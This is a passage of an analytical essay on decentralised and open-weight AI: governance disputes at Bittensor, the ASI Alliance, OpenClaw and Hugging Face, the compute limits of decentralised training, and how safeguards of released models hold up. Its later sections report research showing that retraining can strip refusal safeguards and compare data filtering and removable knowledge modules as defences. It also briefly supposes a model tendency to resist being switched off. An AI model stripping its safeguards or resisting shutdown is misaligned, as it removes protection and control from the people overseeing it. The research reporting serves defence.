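The triumvirate matters more than any of this, and Steeves didn't address it. He said he had no more privileges than an ordinary TAO holder. That may be true under the current rules, but anyone who controlled the upgrades could change them. Bittensor is committed by its charter to preventing central control, so it should be able to show that the triumvirate's three keyholders are independent of each other.

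Covenant's conduct didn't reflect well on decentralisation either. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*, from the cryptocurrency press, reports that the company sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, as it left. TAO fell 15% within two hours of the announcement. Ordinary holders lost money because of a quarrel between two powerful insiders, and some complained that Covenant had given its community no warning.

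Steeves then proposed "lock-based subnet ownership". A team's claim to a subnet would depend on how long it committed to lock up its tokens. Investors would see well in advance if the owner began unlocking them, could sell before the owner did, and could back another team, or even an AI agent, to manage the subnet. This would make it harder for a subnet's owner to leave suddenly, as Covenant had. It wouldn't reduce the power of the triumvirate, and it would give the most influence over subnets to whoever could afford to lock up the most tokens.

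### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

Goertzel's allies had a similar quarrel. The three founders of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance stayed separate organisations but agreed in 2024 to share a token. Holders of SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN could exchange each token for about 0.433 of Fetch.ai's FET.

The Ocean Protocol Foundation left the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in October 2025. By its own account, holders had already exchanged about four-fifths of all OCEAN for FET. Ocean had no way to make those holders change their tokens back, though it could take its name, staff and software with it.

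Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, then accused Ocean of converting about 661 million OCEAN, which he said were meant for the community, into some 286 million FET and sending much of it to be sold. Ocean denied any wrongdoing. The 286 million FET was roughly a tenth of all FET, so whoever could sign for Ocean's wallet could hurt everyone in the alliance, including people who had never dealt with Ocean.

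An alliance spreads power in one respect, since each member can leave and none can give the others orders. But ordinary token holders had little say over the wallet or the departure. The trouble came from the alliance's founding organisations, before ASI:Chain was running, rather than from the rich token holders Goertzel worries about.

### OpenClaw and OpenAI

OpenClaw has no token, so control depends mainly on who pays for the work and who merges the changes. In February 2026, Peter Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but didn't want to build one. OpenAI was already sponsoring the project.

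An OpenAI employee has the final say over OpenClaw, although Deccan Herald's *ChatGPT AI agents* concluded that no single entity would control it any more. When OpenClaw announced its foundation in the summer, it wrote that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." The foundation is an American non-profit that exists to keep the software open and under the permissive MIT licence. Peter works for OpenAI, where he leads Claw Labs, a team that works on improvements for both OpenClaw and OpenAI. OpenAI is also a major donor and helps with the cost of running models.

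Steinberger replies that OpenAI hired him, not OpenClaw, and that the foundation has sponsors rather than owners. He has a point, since the University of Michigan gives more money than OpenAI does. The foundation also has its own paid staff, and it gets maintainers from the Chinese company Tencent and from Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software. In explaining why it joined, Red Hat mentions "a lingering concern" about important projects that have a single corporate backer. OpenAI would find it hard to shut down a project with this many backers.

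A quieter kind of influence is more likely. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hired Steinberger, he said he expected the work on personal agents to become "core to our product offerings". If a volunteer wrote a feature that made it easier to switch from OpenAI's models to a competitor's, a busy maintainer could leave it unmerged for six months without anyone forbidding it, and it would be difficult to prove why.

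OpenClaw Enterprise, which lets companies manage large numbers of agents, is a good test of the arrangement. OpenAI started it and then handed it to the foundation, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*. The foundation now develops it with Red Hat and Nvidia on its own infrastructure and says it will always be free. Users can replace the model, the agent software and the sandbox with other companies' versions, so they don't have to buy anything from OpenAI. Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026) confirms that it too has an MIT licence. The software hasn't reached version 1.0, and the foundation recommends it only for internal pilots.

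OpenAI gave up ownership of this software, which is more than most companies do. But it made the early design decisions that other people will now build on. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* (Franzen, 2026) describes how the version released at the end of August turned the project from a personal agent into something closer to infrastructure for companies, with shared workspaces and different permissions for different staff. That may be a good idea, but Steinberger and his co-developers chose it, not the millions of people who use the program.

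### Hugging Face and Nvidia

Most of the projects described so far depend on Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download open models. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that over 200,000 companies use it. Much AI software also downloads models from the site automatically. If Hugging Face removed a model, existing copies would still work, but many programs that needed to download it would stop working until someone changed the link.

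Huang promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia's chip sales give it a good commercial reason to keep the site open, but less reason to treat other chips fairly. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a worry that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. That wouldn't break Huang's promise, since other hardware would still be allowed. Rival chip designers also use Hugging Face to test and distribute their work, and may become reluctant to rely on a site that their main competitor owns.

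Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly 2026, *It's Official*). But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Delangue came to him about the sale.

Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet. American competition officials have asked whether the purchase would let it control a key distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They have also asked about its purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported in December that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

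The deal is important because Nvidia already has a role in so many of the open projects. It has more than half the market for the chips that train and run most models, it helps to develop OpenClaw Enterprise, and it is the largest contributor of models and data to Hugging Face. Each of these roles may be harmless or even generous, but together they mean that a group could avoid OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and still depend on Nvidia for its chips, its agent software and the website where it publishes.

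Governments could also use Hugging Face to restrict access to models. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Nvidia warned investors that government restrictions might harm the platform. If American officials wanted to make Chinese models hard to get, giving an order to one American company would be much easier than finding everyone who had a copy.

### A few companies in one country

Many of the best models on Hugging Face come from a few Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. These companies compete, so if one stopped publishing its weights, people could switch to another. Users therefore depend less on any one of them than OpenAI's customers depend on OpenAI.

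But all of them answer to the same government. If it told them to keep their next models private, the main supply of strong open weights could stop within a few months. Groups elsewhere would keep what they had already downloaded, but those models would slowly fall behind. Prime Intellect would be affected quickly, because it built INTELLECT-3 on Z.ai's weights. Chinese companies also depend somewhat on outside projects. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have all released products based on OpenClaw, according to Wiener Zeitung's *OpenClaw ist tot, lange lebe OpenClaw*.

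### When people can afford to fork

Defenders of open development have a strong reply, which is that people can leave. If Steinberger began to run OpenClaw for OpenAI's benefit, anyone could fork it and carry on without him. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* makes the same point about the MIT licence, which lets an organisation read, change and copy every layer of the software. OpenAI's customers can change supplier, but they can't take a copy of GPT-6 Astra with them. Even if nobody forks an open project, the threat of a fork may keep its maintainer honest.

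How much this threat is worth depends on what a fork would have to replace:

| What people fork | What they can copy | What they have to replace | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent framework (OpenClaw) | All the code | Maintainers, security fixes and the well-known name | A small team for its own use; a company or foundation for a lasting rival |
| An open-weight model (DeepSeek's R1) | The current weights | The data and computing power for the next model | Many people can adapt it; few can train its successor |
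| A token network (Bittensor) | The code and the record of who owns what | Miners, investors and exchanges willing to trade the new token | A large part of the community, acting together |
| A host (Hugging Face) | Public files whose licences allow it | Storage, bandwidth and the habits of 18 million users | A large company or a government |

Software forks can work well. In March 2024, the company behind Redis, a popular database, moved it to a more restrictive licence. Within about two weeks, former contributors had started a fork called Valkey under the Linux Foundation, with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Ordinary users got a free alternative without organising anything themselves, because three very rich companies also wanted one.

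Without such a backer, people may put up with a bad maintainer even when leaving would be better for them as a group. Suppose 1,000 companies use a framework, and a bad decision costs each of them $5,000 a year. A fork would cost $2 million a year to maintain. Together they lose $5 million, so the fork is worth having, but no single company will spend $2 million to save $5,000. If one company loses $3 million a year, it might pay for the fork alone and would then control it.

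Token networks are harder to leave because the tokens are worth only what other people will pay for them. Many users still left Steem, a blockchain for social media, after the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it in 2020, along with the company's large holding of tokens. They moved to a fork called Hive, which copied other people's balances but left out the company's. Covenant's departure was easier in one way, since a single team can leave without persuading thousands of token holders to follow. Covenant kept its expertise and said it would continue decentralised training elsewhere, but it lost the payments that had attracted its miners.

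Copying a model's weights makes people independent of its current owner only for that model. That may be enough for a hospital that wants the same program to work for five years. It is much less useful to a group trying to build AGI, which would need to pay for each new training run. Hosts are somewhere in between in how easily they can be replaced. A university could store the 100 models it cares about quite cheaply, and Alibaba already runs a rival site called ModelScope, but getting millions of people to look there first is harder.

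Easy forking also has a downside for safety, because it limits the people who control a project whether they are careful or selfish. If OpenClaw's maintainers required a user's approval before an agent could spend money, anyone who found this annoying could delete the rule from their own copy.

Goertzel's plan has the opposite problem. If a copy of Hyperon does work badly without the live network, members who think a small group has captured the network could leave with the code, but they would have to leave most of the intelligence behind. The better his protection against theft works, the more everyone depends on the network's constitution, which he hasn't yet worked out.

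## Whether decentralised projects can reach the frontier

A group that wants to build AGI without relying on anyone else's weights has to train its own models. Few groups can afford enough computers for this, so some have turned to decentralised training. These groups have shown that it works for fairly large models, but their biggest runs have used only about a thousandth of the computation that goes into a frontier model.

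### Why the internet is too slow

In each step of training, the computers process a batch of text, work out how to change every weight to predict that text better, and make the changes. If 20 computers each train a copy of the model on different text, they have to combine their changes regularly or the copies will diverge. Inside a data centre, the chips do this over very fast cables.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through what would happen over home connections, using DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Each change takes up 32 bits, and every computer has to send one full set of changes and receive another. At 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical upload speed for a household, one update takes:

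2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in batches of 63 million, which took about 235,000 updates. At eight days per update, exchanging data would take about 5,000 years. For the computers to exchange an update in ten minutes, the model could have at most about 600 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

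Distance adds a delay even on a fast connection. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that light travels through fibre-optic cable at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and that every connection along the way adds to the delay. He thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Epoch AI is more optimistic in its own article, because researchers have found several ways to reduce the amount of data that computers exchange.

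### How to exchange less data

The simplest way is to combine the copies less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each computer trains alone for up to 500 steps before the group averages the results. That would reduce the 5,000 years to about ten. The model comes out slightly worse, and it gets worse as more computers are added. Using eight computers instead of one harms the model about as much as cutting training by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 computers would need six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. This is a rough guess, since nobody has tried it.

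Participants can also compress what they send. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, divides the weights into groups of 4,096 and sends only the 64 biggest changes in each group. It rounds each change to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to identify which weight changed. Each group therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, about 146 times less. Each computer keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of this to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

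Compression makes each update less accurate, but the damage so far looks modest. INTELLECT-1 combined DiLoCo with a milder form of compression, and Epoch AI estimates that it is about as capable as an ordinary model Alibaba trained around the same time with a similar amount of computation.

With both methods, each participant still has to hold the whole model, which Fortune (2025) described as a ceiling on the size of model that small machines can train. Pluralis avoids this by splitting the model into stages. One computer runs the first few layers and passes its results to the next. This approach suits larger models better. If a model's layers are twice as wide, the computers pass on about twice as much data but do four times as many calculations, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

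Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips (GPUs). Training this way is less efficient. In a later run with 8 billion weights, the machines did useful work at 20.5% of their theoretical speed, according to Pluralis' public dashboard, compared with 40% for a similar model on one server. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead split a mixture of experts, a model in which only a few specialised parts work on each token. Each machine needs less memory because it trains only some of the experts.

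Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after the main training, is easier to distribute. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts take up most of the computing time, and separate computers can make them without communicating with each other. In the asynchronous version, these computers use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, often two to five, so they don't have to wait for the latest weights. But this copy differs slightly from the model being trained, and the training machines have to repeat some of the calculations with the current weights.

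Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing open-weight model on over 800 machines. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say this type of training in general may be the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest decentralised run with a detailed public record. Covenant AI announced it in March 2026, a month before the company left Bittensor. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 72.7 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, whereas the organisers of INTELLECT-1 had approved each participant in advance.

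Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes, uploaded its compressed changes to the model to online storage, and downloaded everyone else's. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the machines spent about 94.5% of their time training, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1. A validator tested a sample of the changes on small pieces of text to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether each participant's changes helped more with its assigned text than with other text. If they didn't, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and the validator gave it a negative score.

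Counts of the participants differ because they measure different things. The model card, as copied in Hugging Face's *Covenant-72B*, gives "20+". BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, gives more than 70. The organisers allowed at most 20 participants to contribute to each update, and an average of 16.9 did. At least 70 contributed over the whole run, as some left and others replaced them.

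BlockEden.xyz also misleadingly describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even after compression, each update was about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than four minutes to upload over a 60 Mbps connection. Covenant-72B is good evidence that strangers with expensive servers can train a model together, but much weaker evidence about what people could do with their laptops.

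The run also depended on a few central services. Participants exchanged their updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose whose work counted.

Lidin and colleagues tested the finished model against INTELLECT-1 and two models from ordinary data centres, K2 from the open research project LLM360 and Meta's Llama 2. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
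|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 32.7 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible next sentence) | 80.6 | 70.3 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 63.3 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B did about as well overall as K2 and a little worse than Llama 2, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored higher than both on MMLU, but probably more because of the choice of data than the training method. It was behind both until Covenant AI switched to better text near the end of training, including instructions, code and mathematics, which raised its MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. The developers also ran all the tests themselves.

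The comparison between Covenant-72B and Llama 2 makes it hard to argue that training over the internet ruins a model. The bigger problem is that Llama 2 came out in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B.

### The gap in computing power

A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is six calculations for each weight and each token. For Covenant-72B this gives:

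6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 floating-point operations. The best decentralised run of early 2026 therefore used about one and a half times as much computation as a frontier run from six years earlier.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B doesn't change this gap much, because its size is within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and newer frontier models have probably used more computation.

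However, Epoch AI finds that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about five-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold. On either estimate, decentralised runs would catch up around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

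Growing 20-fold a year is easy when starting from almost nothing. To see how long such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two other projects that pooled a lot of computing power. One of them, Folding@home, used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. But Kryś and colleagues point out that simulating proteins differs from training a model, so the same machines might have managed far less if used for training. Many volunteers also joined to help with COVID-19 research, and they may be less motivated to help a start-up train a language model.

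Bitcoin pays its participants, who have built up about $30 billion worth of equipment. Their chips are useless for training models, but the same sum spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 calculations, more than Grok 4 needed. Investors would have to put that $30 billion into decentralised training, where the best-known start-ups had raised about $145 million between them by mid-2025.

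From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. That period looks too long, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. By then, frontier runs would have grown nearly 100-fold if they kept their current rate, so decentralised runs would still be about 20 times smaller.

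This strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralised training is technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to reach that scale this decade. The limit is how many good chips people will contribute. The world has plenty of them, since even the largest data centre holds less than 2%, but most belong to companies that have other uses for them.

### Larger runs since March

Several groups have announced larger projects. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, other participants took over its subnet and planned to train a trillion-parameter model in May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. There is no known report that they finished it.

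0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims the record for a model with 107 billion weights, which it says it trained in July 2025 using technology it developed with China Mobile. But a model's size doesn't show how much training it had, and the company said in its announcement that it would release the weights only after training the model again in public. On its website, 0G calls its system a training framework and contrasts it with Covenant-72B, which people can already download. Covenant-72B is the better evidence until outsiders can examine the larger model.

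The runs that developers have finished are much smaller. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a model with 13 billion weights from September 2026. It trained on 62.4 billion tokens, using about a hundredth of Covenant-72B's computation, and Pluralis describes it as a test of its system. At a Bittensor conference the same month, a team called Chutes announced a $6,500 training run for an 8-billion-weight model on gaming chips, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). This is encouraging for people with small budgets, but $6,500 buys very little training by frontier standards.

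Some supporters overstate how close decentralised projects are to the frontier. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece for Fair Observer, the investor Jake Brukhman claims that independent contributors are training "frontier-scale models" and have overcome every major objection. His examples are Covenant-72B and Pluralis' 8-billion-weight run, neither of which is anywhere near frontier scale. At one point in its run, Pluralis was supplying 92% of the computing power itself and outside contributors only 8%. Brukhman's firm, CoinFund, has invested in Pluralis.

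### Open models from large data centres

The best open-weight models are only about six months behind the frontier, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot train them centrally and publish the weights afterwards. Their success is evidence for open release, but it provides almost no evidence about whether volunteers could train a frontier model together.

People who defend decentralised AGI can easily confuse the lag in downloadable models with the lag in decentralised training. Downloadable models are six months behind the best AI, so anyone can soon download something close to it. Decentralised groups are more than four years behind in the computation they can gather for training from scratch, because frontier runs use 1,000 times as much and grow five-fold a year.

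Decentralised projects can narrow the gap in ability by starting from someone else's weights. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model built on Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Nous did the later training entirely on its decentralised network, using machines in different data centres. The resulting model nearly matches an older Hermes model twice its size. This is probably the most practical use of decentralised training for now, but it relies on ByteDance and its competitors continuing to publish their weights.

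A project can also be open without pooling strangers' computers. Marin, an academic project, publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. In September 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token, so the run requires about 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or 2.5 × 10^24, calculations. That is about five times as many as Covenant-72B required, but about 1/200 of the number for Grok 4. Marin expects to finish the main training on 1 December.

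The computing power is a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife. This one donor has enabled a larger open training run than all of Bittensor's payments have so far. Outsiders can watch every step of the run, but they couldn't replace the foundation if it stopped donating.

### Hyperon without large data centres

Goertzel hopes to avoid the whole problem with Hyperon. If it can become generally intelligent without giant data centres, the thousandfold gap hardly matters.

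His strongest technical argument is that some neural networks can learn from nearby information. In ordinary training, a change to an early layer depends on calculations in all the later ones, so the machines must constantly wait for each other. Toth and Oprisa tested a related idea for their company, Spheroid Labs, in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026). They divided a small model into blocks and gave each block its own training target, so it could learn without the others. The model's prediction error was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a similar model they trained in the usual way.

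So local learning can work with little loss, at least in a very small model. It worked less well when updates arrived late. In a shorter test with a simulated internet connection, only 42% of updates arrived in time, and the error rose from 2.10 to 2.60. BlockTrain also differs from Goertzel's method, and nobody has shown that either works at close to frontier scale.

Hyperon's explicit reasoning could also be slowed by spreading the AtomSpace across distant computers. Suppose a line of reasoning needs a million facts, each depending on the one before. If they are all in one computer's memory and each takes a ten-millionth of a second to find, the search takes a tenth of a second. If each fact has to come from a computer across the world and takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the search takes about 28 hours. A sensible design would keep related facts on the same computer and run many searches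 at once, but general intelligence may often need to connect facts that nobody expected to be related.

At present, Hyperon also depends on data centres indirectly, because OmegaClaw needs a language model. It can use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which those companies trained in the kind of data centre that Hyperon is supposed to make unnecessary. A fair test would count the computation used in that training. Goertzel's team could give OmegaClaw only a small language model, add the Hyperon parts, and see whether it matched a system that had used 100 times more computation. Until someone does this, his claim is only a hope about an unfinished design, and it can't justify much confidence that AGI won't need big data centres.

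### Data centres as a point of oversight

Governments have good reasons to watch computing power, because large data centres are hard to hide, a few companies make the advanced chips, and officials can count the calculations in a training run. Data and algorithms are much harder to track, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models that take more than 10^25 calculations to train. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, though a run at Folding@home's peak speed would use twice the threshold.

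Decentralised training weakens this kind of oversight, because there may be no large site to inspect and no single owner to ask. This matters less for frontier models, since data centres should remain worth inspecting for several years. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that fears about spreading training over many sites are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even if they divide it between many sites. This supports the case for a pause on the largest training runs and is evidence against Goertzel's view that nobody could enforce one.

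Reinforcement learning might help decentralised projects reach the frontier, since it needs less communication and companies are using more of it. Erdil cautions that researchers don't yet understand it well enough to say how far this will go.

Oversight of data centres works less well for keeping a particular ability out of reach, because training gets more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 5 × 10^26 calculations to train, and better methods cut the calculations needed by two-thirds each year. After three years, training would take about 2 × 10^25, as many as Folding@home could have done in 100 days. A limit on large data centres would therefore delay the spread of that ability by about three years if nobody published a capable model sooner. But at the current pace, a company with a large data centre would probably release the weights of a comparable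 model within about six months, long before volunteers could train one.

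## Whether a released system can be altered, copied or recalled

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the faulty one would have stayed on people's computers.

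The developer of an open system can still do a few things after releasing it, but most of them work only on people who cooperate:

| What the developer does | Whom it affects | What happens to copies people already have |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a patch or a safer model | People who install it | Nothing, unless their owners update them |
| Revokes the licence | People who obey licences or whom the developer can sue | They keep working |
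| Asks hosts to delist the files | People who haven't downloaded them yet | They keep working, and their owners can upload them elsewhere |
| Cuts off its own hosted service | Users of that service | They keep working |
| Changes the rules of a live network | Members who accept the change | Members who refuse can run a fork, if enough of them agree |

Patches work better for code than for weights. Most users of an agent framework want security fixes, and some software installs them automatically. But someone who wants a model's dangerous ability has no reason to switch to a version without it.

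Many open licences don't let the developer revoke them. Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss, describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. Even where a developer can end a licence, a criminal can ignore it. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, nobody can revoke a download or limit how heavily people use a model on their own hardware. Removing a model from Hugging Face probably does more good than ending its licence, because most people won't search hard for another copy, although a determined attacker will.

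One proposal would control downloaded copies through the chips that run them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 design from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. But the chips people already own would keep working, and whoever issued the licences could switch off anyone's AI, which is the kind of power open projects exist largely to prevent.

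### How long safeguards last

Developers can publish filters along with an open model, but users can delete them. Most developers therefore also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. This training tends to leave the underlying knowledge in the model, so a modest amount of further training can make it available again.

Some researchers have designed safeguards to resist such retraining. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams tested these safeguards, even the best lasted for only several hundred steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. They conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder. Few developers seem to check how hard it is. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported testing it against malicious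 retraining before release.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. A simple program searched every document for listed terms, and more than 90% of the documents contained too few to need further review. In one version of the filter, a small language model then classified some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

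O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the models couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on ordinary Wikipedia text. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working under the same retraining.

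This is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps is still not many. The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage several thousand more. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material. The collection they used and its test questions had cost its makers over $200,000, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. If they are right, filtering would do more to stop an amateur than to stop a government with its own biologists.

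O'Brien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate 1,000 questions, each meant to be easy for a non-expert who had read a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, which is an important weakness in filtering. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood both retraining and access to the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can look up an answer, a person could too, so the model may not be adding much. That is fair for a single fact, but less reassuring for an agent that can read and combine hundreds of papers, which is what people want from AGI. But human experts search a subject better than beginners, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

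Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed abusive text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, whereas a general tendency can arise without any particular fact. So there is little reason to expect a filter to remove, for example, a tendency to resist being switched off.

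The method may also be hard to apply well. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues tried training their models on false information about biological threats, but this barely helped and often made the models better at the test questions.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering a model's training data withholds the removed knowledge from vaccine laboratories as well as terrorists. A developer who also wanted to serve the laboratories would have to train a second model, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

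In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to produce versions of a model with and without sensitive knowledge from one training run. Their method, GRAM, gives a model a large general part and several small modules, one for each sensitive field. In their main experiment, the fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. When the model trained on a virology paper, the virology module always changed, but the general part changed only half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collected in the module, which the developer could delete afterwards. Keeping or deleting each of the four modules gives 16 possible versions of the model.

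An earlier project, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), used a related method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It also showed that such methods can make training much less efficient. By the end of training, a model made with an older variant of the method was only about as good as a filtered model had been a fifth of the way through.

GRAM seems to avoid most of this drawback. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and it worked better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues measured the remaining ability as the share of an ordinary training run needed to make a model equally good at predicting text in the deleted field. When they labelled only half the data, that share was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering. The filter missed the unlabelled documents, but GRAM's modules seem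 to have absorbed much of what was in them. The 60% isn't all dangerous knowledge, since a model can predict much of a virology paper just by knowing English.

The developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before openly publishing the weights, because anyone could turn a disabled module back on. The developer could keep the full version and offer it as a service to approved laboratories. Amodei had this research in mind when he wrote on Anthropic's website in July that there may be promising ways to make open models safer.

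The evidence that GRAM resists attackers is much thinner than the evidence for filtering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it. They also haven't tested what happens when a developer trains the model further to follow instructions. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Some harmful knowledge may also be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. For example, a model that is good at finding security flaws to repair them has most of what it needs to exploit them.

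### Goertzel's plan for a mind that nobody can carry off

Goertzel starts from the same problem, but his answer is to release a system whose most dangerous ability never exists as a file. He calls this "cryptographic laterality". For an attacker with a given budget and a given amount of time, he wants:

best copy the attacker could extract < danger threshold < whole network

The network's capability could be far above the threshold for a catastrophe as long as every part that someone could steal stayed below it.

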